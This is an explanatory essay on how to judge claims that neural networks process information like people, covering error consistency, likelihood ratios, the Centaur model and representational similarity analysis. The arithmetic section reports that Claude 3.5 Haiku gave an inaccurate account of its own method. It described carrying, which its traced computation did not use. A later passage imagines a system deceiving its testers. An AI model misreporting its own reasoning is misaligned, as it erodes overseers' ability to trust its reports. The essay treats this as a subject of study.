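# What evidence should justify claims that neural networks process information like humans

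## What could it mean for a neural network to process information like a human?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples to do tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, transcribing speech and holding a conversation. Researchers who study them often claim that a network does such a task the way a person does. That claim can mean several things, and it may be true of a network in one sense and false in another.

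The question matters to cognitive science because a network that worked as people do would be a model of the mind that scientists could inspect, retrain and damage. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists testing hypotheses about human processing among the main uses of such networks. The question also matters to AI safety because people want to predict what a network will do in untested situations. If it reaches its answers the way people do, people should be able to foresee its failures. Some arguments for optimism about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend) rely on this kind of similarity.

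### Networks, training and representations

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum to produce its activation. A picture or a sentence enters the first layer as a list of numbers, and the activations of the last layer give the output, such as the probability that the picture shows a dog.

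A neural network gets its weights through training, which usually starts from random values. The training program runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. A language model is a network trained this way to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. To write, it predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Chat systems such as Claude and ChatGPT are language models with further training. Their developers choose the training data and goal, but the network develops its method for reaching that goal during training. The method is encoded in billions of weights, and developers then have to work out what it is. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares this work to neuroscience.

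Much of the evidence concerns representations, which are patterns of activity in a brain or network that carry information about an input and that later processing can use. The form of a representation matters as well as its content. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) illustrated this with numerals in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision*. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult.

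### Marr's three levels

Marr argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the device solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level covers how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and what procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

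David Marr illustrated the computational level with a cash register. At this level, the register adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions define addition regardless of how the machine performs it.

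A child who has learned column addition solves 36 + 59 from the right, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. A lookup table with 10,000 entries, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, gives the same answer without any carrying. The user finds row 36 and column 59 and reads off 95. The two methods agree on every sum in the table, but only the child's method can solve 136 + 59, because the table has no entry for it. An abacus looks less like pencil and paper than the table does, but its user also carries, by clearing a full rod and pushing up one bead on the next. The table therefore differs from the child's method at the algorithmic level, while the abacus differs only in its implementation. Marr made the same point about a child and a cash register, which may use the same algorithm although one runs on neurons and the other on transistors.

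Language models can do arithmetic differently from the way people are taught to do it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, answers 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. They found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is about 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to recall that the sum ends in 5. Together, the paths give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether the last-digit component affects the model's output. The same component is active when the model predicts the year in a journal citation, and when they replaced "6 + 9" with "9 + 9" there, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Their tools gave a satisfying explanation for only about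 a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations were partial, so they could in principle have missed a carrying step.

Other groups give different accounts of how language models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models place numbers along a helix and proposed that they add by rotating it, much like moving the hand of a clock. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely independent circuits for the ones, tens and hundreds digits in Meta's Llama 3 8B, and signs that a separate mechanism handles carries. The models may use different algorithms, or these may be partial descriptions of similar ones. It is hard to tell because the studies used different models and tools.

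Whether a model adds like a person can also depend on whether it does the sum in a single pass or writes out its working. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sorts thousands of statements from written solutions to four- and six-digit sums, and many of them explicitly add a carry from an earlier column.

### Eight things "like a human" can mean

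| Claim | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Same answers | The outputs, over some set of inputs |
| Same errors | Which inputs go wrong, and in what way |
| Same information | What later processing could read from the internal activity |
| Same similarity structure | Which inputs the internal activity treats as alike and which as different |
| Same order of steps | The sequence of stages between input and output |
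| Same order of learning | The sequence in which abilities appear |
| Same concepts | How the system groups things, and how it extends the groups to new cases |
| Same algorithm | The representations together with the whole procedure that works on them |

A processing claim is a claim that two systems produce the same outputs by the same steps. The rows on steps and algorithm contain processing claims. Claims in the other rows can be evidence for a processing claim, but the claim in any row can be true while the one below it is false.

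*Same answers, different errors.* In mental rotation, people judge whether two objects are the same one turned round. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) compares a network with two groups of people on 550 trials. The network and the first group both scored 96.18%. To see whether they slipped on the same trials, the comparison uses error consistency, which discounts agreement due to luck. Two test-takers who each get 96% right will be both right or both wrong on about 92% of the questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Error consistency is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most there could be:

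κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the mistakes overlap only as much as chance would predict, and 1 means they overlap perfectly. The two human groups scored 0.163 with each other, while the network scored 0.01 with the first group and 0.08 with the second. These figures are rough because, at that accuracy, each side made only about 20 to 30 mistakes, but they give no evidence that the network makes the same mistakes as people.

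A neural network can make the same errors as people while using different information. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices, including bad ones, better than models built for that purpose. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) point to later tests in which Centaur often still fit people's choices after experimenters had removed the task instructions or made them misleading. People in those experiments had to use the meaning of the instructions, whereas Centaur apparently relied on other information.

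Two representations can carry the same information but differ in which items they represent as similar. For example, tally marks and binary digits can both record any number from 0 to 8. In tally marks, 7 and 8 differ by one stroke, while 0 and 8 differ by eight. In four-digit binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so they differ in every digit, while 0 is 0000 and differs from 8 in only one.

Two systems can have the same similarity structure but use different steps. For example, two people may agree entirely about which numbers are close to each other but add 36 and 59 differently. One starts with the ones and carries, while the other adds 30 and 50 first, then adds the 15 from 6 + 9.

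A neural network could follow the same steps as a human without having learned them the same way. A child and a cash register may both add from right to left, but the child took years to learn the method and the register was built to use it. Headlines often conflate processing information like a human with learning like one. Quanta Magazine's *Some Neural Networks Learn Language Like Humans* reports an experiment in which the electrical response of listeners' brainstems to the syllable "bah" closely resembled the average activity in an early layer of a network. The likeness even extended to a difference of about a thousandth of a second between English and Spanish. The match is impressive, but the researchers took the network's signal after training had finished, so it leaves open whether the network and an infant acquire speech sounds in the same order.

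Two learners can learn words in the same order and still form different concepts. For example, two children can both learn "fish", then "whale", then "mammal", and one of them may still count the whale as a fish.

A neural network can share concepts with humans but use a different algorithm. Claude 3.5 Haiku, like many schoolchildren, has in effect memorised the sums of single digits, including the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But the evidence from Lindsey and colleagues suggests that the model uses that fact differently from a child adding with a pencil.

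### Sameness comes in degrees

Matching on outputs is a very weak condition. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) points out that for any algorithm over a finite set of inputs, infinitely many others give identical outputs. At the opposite extreme, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems strongly equivalent only if they run the same algorithm on the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues think this is too strict for comparing a brain with a computer, and propose an intermediate standard based on whether both systems show the same broad features of problem-solving, such as trying, failing and revising, however each one implements them. Whether they do is worth knowing, but a system could meet this standard with an algorithm no human has ever used.

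The right level of detail for a comparison depends on the question. "Use memorised sums of single digits, then combine the parts" describes both the schoolchild and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but "carry the 1" describes only the child. In finer detail, even two children can differ, because one recalls 6 + 9 and the other counts on her fingers. Comparisons with brains also require choosing a level of detail. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) examines whether single units in a network should correspond to single units in a brain, or whether it is enough that some weighted mixture of the network's units reproduces the brain's activity. A claim of similarity can hardly be wrong if it doesn't specify the level of detail, since some description is always coarse enough to fit both.

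A neural network can also resemble humans more on some tasks than on others. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) reviews cases in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, makes errors much like people's. For example, its probability judgements deviate from the rules of probability in the same systematic directions as human judgements. However, a person who can count 30 letters would not find 29 harder, whereas GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, probably because the number 30 appears more often in text.

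### People as the yardstick

If likeness has degrees, a claim that a network is like a human needs some standard for how much likeness is enough. Total agreement is the wrong standard because people do not meet it themselves. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked about 1,800 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and asked each question twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but average agreement between two people was 50%. From these answers, the researchers estimated that at least ten to thirty distinguishable versions of a common noun's meaning are in use. Participants were mostly unaware of this and tended to assume that about two thirds of others would agree with them, whatever the true share.

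Those two percentages correspond to two limits on a model's score. The first is the noise ceiling, the highest score any model could reach given how unreliable the human data are. If someone changes their answer to one question in eight when asked again, even a perfect model of that person can't predict every answer. Brain recordings are noisier still, so researchers estimate the ceiling by repeating the measurement and checking how well one half of the data predicts the other. The second limit is how well one person's data predict another's. It is usually lower, because it reflects real differences between people as well as noise.

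Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, argue that the second limit should decide whether a model counts as brain-like. They propose choosing a measure of distance and applying it between every pair of brains, then between the model and each brain. The model passes if the two sets of distances are statistically indistinguishable and the model's distances are not systematically larger. They ask for the same comparison on behaviour. A test on a handful of brains will detect only large differences, so a pass means little without plenty of data. On common benchmarks for the part of the monkey brain that recognises objects, models reach about 90% of the agreement between one animal and another, which leaves much less room for improvement than the noise ceiling implies. For a region of the frontal cortex, the best models remain far below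 the level of agreement between animals.

The same standard applies to errors. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) showed silhouettes of objects to 45 vision models and compared the results with those of ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Only four of those made errors that resembled people's errors as closely as people's errors resemble each other's. The other thirty reached a median of 78% of that level. Xu and colleagues tested a different set of models on blurred and otherwise distorted photographs and found that none approached the level of similarity between people overall.

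*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that it is mathematically possible for a model to score even above the human average. That average comes from comparing each person with all the others, including their individual quirks. A model whose answers are closer to the typical human answer than to any one person's may therefore agree with people more than they agree with one another.

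A model that reaches the yardstick on one measure may not reach it on another. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compares how scores vary across all brain regions for models that score equally well on a single region. Comparing one person's brain with another's gives a characteristic profile of scores across regions. Every model fell short of that profile, and the models with the best single-region scores were often not the closest to it.

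## When does a similarity count as evidence of shared processing?

A network can match people on some measure as closely as people match one another and still not work as they do, because a different process could produce the same match. Concluding that the network works as people do because such a network would produce the match is a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. Similarly, a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because a burst pipe would wet it too.

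Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, wrote out published arguments about networks and brains in formal logic and found a flaw in them. One argument concluded from a correlation between networks and brain scans that networks are "a suitable computational basis" for the brain. This would be valid if every model that correlates with human data did what humans do, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone believes that once it is stated.

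They also found that researchers apply a double standard. If shared processing implies a match, then a mismatch implies that the processing differs, but researchers seldom draw that conclusion. For example, altering a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice can make a network label it a gibbon. Researchers tend to respond by proposing different training or an extra component, while still treating the network as a model of human vision. That can be reasonable, since the failure may come from something incidental, such as the choice of training photographs, but a success may also have an incidental cause.

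Guest and Martin don't ask scientists to prove shared processing by deduction. Some careful authors already soften their conclusions with "may", but readers can't tell from that word how strongly a match supports the conclusion.

### How much should a match change anyone's mind?

Whether a match between a neural network and humans counts as evidence of shared processing depends on how likely the match is if they share the processing and how likely it is if they don't. The chance of a match without shared processing can be called the false-match rate.

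Suppose that 20 of 100 networks do a task the way people do. On a lenient test, 90% of those 20 match humans, and so do 60% of the other 80. That gives 18 matches from networks that share the human processing and 48 from networks that don't, so a match raises the probability of shared processing only from 20% to 27%. On a strict test, 70% of the networks that share the processing match, and 7% of the others do. That gives 14 matches from the first group and about 6 from the second, so a match raises the probability from 20% to 71%.

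The general rule is:

odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match if shared / chance of a match if not shared)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It is 1.5 for the lenient test and 10 for the strict one.

| Test | Match expected if shared | Match expected if not shared | Belief after a match | Belief after no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
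| Strict | 70% | 7% | 71% | 7% |

Passing the strict test is much better evidence of shared processing than passing the lenient test, even though a network that shares the processing is less likely to pass the strict one. Failing one test is about as informative as failing the other. A lenient test is therefore a good way to rule claims out, and Guest and Martin found that researchers neglect this use.

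The starting figure of 20% is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. After a match on the strict test, someone who started at 5% confidence in the claim should move to 34%, and someone who started at 50% should move to 91%. The false-match rate is less subjective, because researchers can estimate it by running control models, which are deliberately simple or untrained systems, through the same test. If the controls also match people, the rate is high.

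Likelihood ratios multiply when results are independent. Ten independent matches on lenient tests would raise the probability of shared processing from 20% to about 94%. But if one cause, such as training on human writing, produces all ten, the tenth match adds almost nothing to the first.

### What else could produce the match?

Several rival explanations raise the false-match rate, and each calls for its own control.

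| Rival explanation | How it produces a match | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | The network learned from records of human behaviour or from text describing it | Train a comparable network without that material |
| Shared task demands | Anything that does the task well must respond to the same things | Compare systems that do the task equally well by known, different methods |
| Shared low-level cues | Both systems respond to something simple, such as the length of a word or the brightness of a picture | Vary the cue separately from the property of interest |
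| Flexible fitting | The mapping from network to human data has enough adjustable weights to link almost anything | Score the mapping on new data, and fit it to an untrained network as well |
| The analyst's choice | The researcher tries many layers or measures and reports the best | Choose the layer and measure in advance, or confirm the result on fresh data |

Choosing which layer to report can by itself make a chance match much more likely. If each of 20 layers independently had a 5% chance of matching by luck, at least one would match 64% of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

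Shared data is the hardest rival explanation to exclude for language models, because few outsiders know exactly what the models were trained on. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues point out in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) that Meta has not disclosed the precise training text of its model Llama 3.1. The text may include descriptions of brain-imaging experiments, which could give the model an advantage in predicting brain scans.

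Good predictions on new data rule out simple memorisation, but not most of the other rival explanations. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, describe networks trained on simulated orbits that were all generated by Newton's laws. The networks predicted the orbits very accurately but failed on related physics tasks, which suggests that they had learned to predict the paths in some other way. If a network can predict this well without learning the simple law behind all its training data, accurate prediction of human choices is weak evidence that a network has learned the procedure humans use.

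### Tests that a false claim would probably fail

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false claim would very probably have failed it, which means that a severe test has a low false-match rate. Her standard needs no starting belief, so it will suit readers who find the 20% arbitrary. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues have urged researchers to test networks severely as models of the mind. They favour experiments that vary the factor a theory predicts will matter, rather than benchmarks that measure overall predictive accuracy.

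Guest and Martin show why overall behaviour is a weak test of shared processing. They imagine two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and tell the same time, but one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip, so opening one would not show you how the other works. Philosophers call it multiple realisability when very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

A well-chosen test can still distinguish the clocks by their behaviour. If nobody winds the clockwork clock, it stops when its spring runs down, while the digital clock keeps going until its battery dies. Watching them side by side for an afternoon would not reveal this difference. Comparisons between networks and people likewise need conditions under which different procedures give different results.

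Behaviour may not be enough, however many conditions an experimenter tests. In 2011, the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a stricter rule, the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. Under 3M, a model explains how something works only if its parts correspond to parts of the real mechanism and the dependencies among its parts correspond to real causal relations. A model of column addition that includes a carried digit meets the rule only if something in the head of the person adding holds that digit and affects the next column.

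Few networks could pass 3M if it meant matching units to neurons one by one. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a looser version, 3M++. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) draw two conditions from it. The model must take the same type of input as people and broadly predict their behaviour, and its internal workings must correspond meaningfully to human neural mechanisms at a suitable level of abstraction. They conclude that current language models fall short. The looser rule is more practical, but whether a model passes depends heavily on who decides which level is suitable.

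We can still learn something about people from a model that fails 3M++. Suzuki and Sugawara compare language models with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of counter on a grid and moved any counter with too few neighbours of its own kind. Even when each counter needed only about a third of its neighbours to be like it, the grid became segregated. The model didn't explain why any real city is segregated, but it weakened the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice. In the same way, a language model that learns grammar without built-in grammatical rules can weaken the belief that such rules are necessary. This argument doesn't depend on shared processing. However, language models may read thousands of times more words than a child hears, so their success leaves open whether a child could learn grammar without built-in rules from so few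 words.

The University of Glasgow's *Researchers propose a roadmap to understand whether AI models and the human* (2022) describes a proposal by Philippe Schyns and colleagues for establishing shared processing. They would first show that the brain and the network recognise a thing from the same features, and then that both process those features through the same steps. Suppose people recognise a colleague by her eyes and mouth while a network relies on her hairline. The two may name her equally often, but comparing their later steps would be pointless because they are working on different information. Comparing features is also easier than comparing steps, which requires access to what happens between the image and the name. An experimenter can compare features by covering parts of the face to see which ones matter.

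### Centaur and its critics

Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on choices from psychology experiments, illustrates these standards. Marcel Binz and colleagues transcribed experiments with about 60,000 participants into text by hand, then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and the participant's earlier choices. Orr, Cranford and colleagues report in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that the preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition. Binz and colleagues softened this claim in the version published in *Nature* in 2025, presenting Centaur as a step towards a unified theory.

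Serre and Pavlick report that Centaur still outperformed purpose-built models on participants whose data Binz and colleagues had kept out of training, and that it also handled new variations of familiar tasks. One was a version of the two-step task, in which a player looks for treasure in space. The player picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and otherwise to the other planet. The player then picks one of the two aliens there, and each alien's chance of handing over treasure drifts slowly. When Binz and colleagues replaced the rockets with magic carpets, Centaur still predicted people's choices well.

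The two-step task is designed to distinguish two ways of choosing. Suppose a rocket flies to the planet it visits less often and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever led to treasure will pick the same rocket again. A player who considers where each rocket usually goes will switch, because the other rocket visits that planet more often. People range from one strategy to the other, and when Centaur played the game itself, its choices showed a similar spread.

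Centaur's training data included the space version of the task, and a flexible enough learner trained on that data would reproduce the spread whatever its internal steps. Reproducing the spread would be strong evidence in a model that had never seen people play. Training on people's choices raises the false-match rate, which the task was meant to keep low.

Orr and colleagues argue that a theory of the mind has to rule out some possible behavior. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to become easier to reach as time passes. Centaur's method would probably fit data showing those patterns just as well. They also note that the model has about 7,000 parameters for every human choice in its training data. That figure exaggerates how freely the model could fit the data, since Binz and colleagues left Llama's original weights alone and trained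 a small set of added ones, and Centaur also did well on new participants. The argument about excluded data is stronger, and it suggests fine-tuning the same base model on invented participants with impossible memories as a control. If the resulting model predicted them as well as Centaur predicts people, Centaur's success would be weak evidence about human processing.

Da Pelo and colleagues ran a different control. They gave each of five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, a file about the game, but did not fine-tune them on human choices. They then compared the models with Centaur on negative log-likelihood, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower scores are better, and random guessing scores 0.693. The last column below gives each score as a typical probability.

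| System | Average surprise | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the file | 0.54 | 58% |
| The other four models with the file | 0.55 to 0.58 | 56% to 58% |
| Published cognitive model | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning | 0.63 | 53% |
| Random guessing | 0.693 | 50% |

The five controls came close to Centaur, but four were significantly worse. The difference for the fifth, Maverick, was not statistically significant, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration that the two are equal. The comparison is also approximate, because Da Pelo and colleagues tested 300 decisions and estimated each control's probabilities by asking it the same question 150 times, whereas Centaur's probabilities come directly from its output.

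The file matters even more because it listed, trial by trial, which aliens would hand over treasure. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the payoffs for the current trial, Maverick's surprise rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, almost the level of random guessing. The control therefore shows that a system can come close to Centaur's score by using information that no participant had. It doesn't show that Centaur's score is easy to get, because Centaur had no list of payoffs either.

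The critics have a stronger argument about human response times. People take longer over choices that are more uncertain, and the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions accounted for 87% of the variance in response times, compared with 75% for unmodified Llama. Da Pelo and colleagues object that this uncertainty is calculated from the same choice probabilities that Centaur learned to get right, so any model that predicted the choices perfectly would also predict the times. If so, the two results are not independent evidence, and their likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied.

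Binz and colleagues also reported that fine-tuning made Centaur's internal activity better at predicting brain scans, with a peak correlation of about 0.37. To show how little such figures may mean, Da Pelo and colleagues gave three of their models one example and asked them to write down the expected activity of 14 brain regions at each decision. The answers correlated with real scans at 0.86 to 0.93. Much of this correlation may come from copying the example, since some regions are more active than others throughout the task. Binz and colleagues fitted each region separately, so copying these differences between regions would not have helped Centaur. The control therefore shows a weakness in one way of measuring similarity but has little bearing on the figure of 0.37.

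Centaur was also trained to predict people's choices. A participant picks a rocket in order to find treasure, while Centaur predicts the next pick from what the participant has done so far. A friend who had watched someone play for an hour could do this fairly well from the player's habits alone. That would help to explain why Centaur could often predict choices without the task instructions. Serre and Pavlick regard relying on such patterns as incompatible with the way people decide. Removing the instructions was therefore a fairly severe test of the claim that Centaur processes information like humans, and Centaur did badly on it because it often still predicted well. The evidence so far supports calling Centaur a very good predictor of choices, but gives little reason to think it makes them as people do.

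### The opposite mistake

People readily see minds in things that behave a little like them, which is called anthropomorphic bias. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) examines a remedy that some scientists recommend: behaviour should count as evidence of a cognitive ability only if the system also has some feature that a theory links to that ability. In Rushing's probabilistic terms, the rule sets the likelihood ratio for any behaviour at exactly 1 when the feature is missing. That seems too strong. If a system without the feature deceived its testers a thousand times, someone following the rule would learn nothing about its capacity for deception. A low likelihood ratio is often justified, but it should be based on controls and known rival explanations rather than a blanket rule.

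Anthropocentric bias is the reverse habit of denying that a system has an ability because it falls short of people in some irrelevant way, or has the ability in an unfamiliar form. Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they manage on a given occasion. A person who understands multiplication may fail to multiply two four-digit numbers in her head because she loses track of the digits. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. The altered panda may be an example, because the network receives pixel changes too faint for the human eye. Part of the difference may therefore lie in eyesight rather than in how the two recognise animals.

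Test conditions can create the same problem. In the go/no-go task, people press a button for some signals and hold back for others. Orr and colleagues point out that Centaur received a written version of such experiments, while the original participants saw pictures and worked under time limits. Nobody had tested people on the written version. If people respond differently to it, the format might explain a mismatch between them and Centaur.

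The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias in judgements of language models. One is to treat any failure as proof that the model lacks an ability, when something incidental may have caused the failure. The other is to dismiss a success because the model used a method that people don't use. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 by an odd method, which is evidence against the claim that it adds as people do, but not against its ability to add. Evidence can settle whether a system has an ability without settling whether it uses the human method, and vice versa.

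Da Pelo and colleagues risk this bias when they grade Centaur on four components of human learning in the two-step task. They credit it with one, keeping information available between a choice and its outcome. They mark it down because its memory has no human-like limit, its weights stay fixed during the game, and it has no explicit step that combines the rockets' odds with the value of each planet. The point about memory is fair. But a language model can adapt to what it reads through changes in its activity alone, so Centaur might keep running estimates of each alien's value without changing its weights, and might also combine them with the rockets' odds. Da Pelo and colleagues base their grades for learning and planning on a general description of the architecture. To find out whether Centaur does these computations, researchers would have to examine its activity during the game and intervene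 on it.

The same caution applies to failures on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in several tries was enough. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all four variants, their average score fell to 85.8%.

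The perfect score with several tries suggests that the best models have the abilities these questions require but use them unreliably. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that only 316 of the 544 questions include a picture, yet visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. This pattern suggests that the models have trouble taking in images, and it gives much less reason to doubt their reasoning about what they have taken in.

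The scores can't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that were hard for models. At least one of five models had to get each original question wrong at least once in four tries, and reviewers also had to find the failure absurd. If a model gets one everyday question in a thousand wrong, anyone who collects enough of those questions can build an exam that the model fails badly. The same method would work against people. Almost no one could pass an exam that required repeating 30-digit numbers after one reading, which a language model could do easily.

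The failures are still informative despite the selection. A person with time to look at a neon sign can usually name the colour of the third letter in each word, and a model that can't do so reliably is probably getting the information in some other way. How strongly this counts as evidence about the later steps depends on how people do under similar limits. If people who saw the sign for a fifth of a second made the same mistakes as the models, the failures would suggest that the models have a poor view of the picture. If people's mistakes were different even then, the case for different processing would be stronger.

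## What does representational similarity analysis show, and what does it miss?

Comparing the inside of a brain with the inside of a neural network is difficult because nobody knows which unit in the network to match with which neuron. Brain scanners also measure activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons, rather than in single neurons. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed a way round this in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Their method, RSA, compares two systems by testing whether they treat the same pairs of inputs as alike or different. This is like comparing a mileage chart in miles with one in kilometres. The two can give the same distances between ten towns, although neither shows where any town is.

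RSA has three steps:

1. Present the same inputs to both systems and record the pattern of activity that each input produces.
2. Within each system, calculate how different the patterns are for every pair of inputs. The results form a table of dissimilarities.
3. Correlate the two tables. The correlation is the RSA score.

The researcher chooses the measure of difference in step 2 and the type of correlation in step 3. The tables grow quickly with the number of pictures, and 92 pictures give 4,186 pairs.

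Because the method doesn't require matching units to neurons, it let researchers compare systems recorded with different instruments. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early case in which humans and macaques looked at the same 92 pictures. The macaque data came from electrodes and the human data from a scanner. The tables for the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a region important for recognising objects, matched closely. In both species, living and non-living things were further apart than, for example, human bodies and human faces. Basic RSA also has no adjustable weights linking one system to the other, so flexible fitting can't explain a match.

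### A worked example with four stimuli

Three hypothetical systems each represent a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, using one unit for colour and one for shape. In system A, a change of colour shifts the colour unit by 3, and a change of shape shifts the shape unit by 1. In system B, colour shifts its unit by 1 and shape has no effect. In system C, colour shifts its unit by 1 and shape shifts its unit by 3. The squared Euclidean distance between two patterns is the sum of the squared differences across units, so the squared distance between the red square and the blue circle in system A is 3² + 1² = 10.

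| Pairs that differ in | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only (2 pairs) | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Colour only (2 pairs) | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Both (2 pairs) | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The Pearson correlation between the six distances in A and the six in B is about 0.99, and between A and C it is about −0.32. A and C carry exactly the same information, since a later step could recover both colour and shape from either. No later step could recover shape from B, because B doesn't distinguish squares from circles. Someone who relied on the correlations would still conclude that A works like B.

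This happens because the strongest feature dominates the table. Colour accounts for 90% of the variance in A's activity, so a system that encodes only colour reproduces nearly all the pattern in A's distances. The type of correlation changes the scores but not their order here. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, gives 0.87 for A and B and 0.50 for A and C.

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain that the table captures which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it de-emphasises. By that standard A and C differ, and the difference can matter. If random noise with a standard deviation of 1 disturbed every unit, a later step that read shape from A would be wrong about 31% of the time, and one that read colour would be wrong about 7% of the time. In C, the error rates would be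 about 7% for shape and 31% for colour.

The tables also contain information that the score leaves out. A linear decoder reads out a feature by taking a weighted sum of the units' activity, and *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that the full table of distances captures what information is available to any such decoder. The zeros in B's column show that shape is missing. Correlation discards this information because it depends only on how the distances vary, not on their average size. Zeros are harder to spot in real recordings because noise makes identical patterns look slightly different, which raises the measured distances. Researchers can correct for this by multiplying the differences found in two separate sets of recordings. If the noise in the two sets is independent, it cancels out on average, so a true distance of zero averages zero.

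### Easy features take up more room

The weights of 3 and 1 in the example were arbitrary. In a trained network, the corresponding weights can depend on incidental details of training. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two features of strings of 32 zeros and ones, each through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one particular digit, and the hard feature was whether four other digits contained an odd number of ones. The remaining 27 digits were noise.

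After training, the networks got both answers right every time on new strings, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which that layer's activity varied most, a network still identified the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better than chance on the hard feature. The full network did use the hard feature, because pushing the activity along that feature's direction flipped the network's answers about it without changing its answers about the easy one.

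Learning order explains part of the imbalance. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap closed only when Lampinen and colleagues also counted activity related to any combination of the four relevant digits, because a network can build a hard feature from many different combinations. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, though the networks had mastered both.

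These biases distort RSA. Lampinen and colleagues trained five networks on each pair of features they tested, then compared all the networks. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. In some cases, a network looked more similar to one computing entirely different features than to one computing the same features. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance made little difference.

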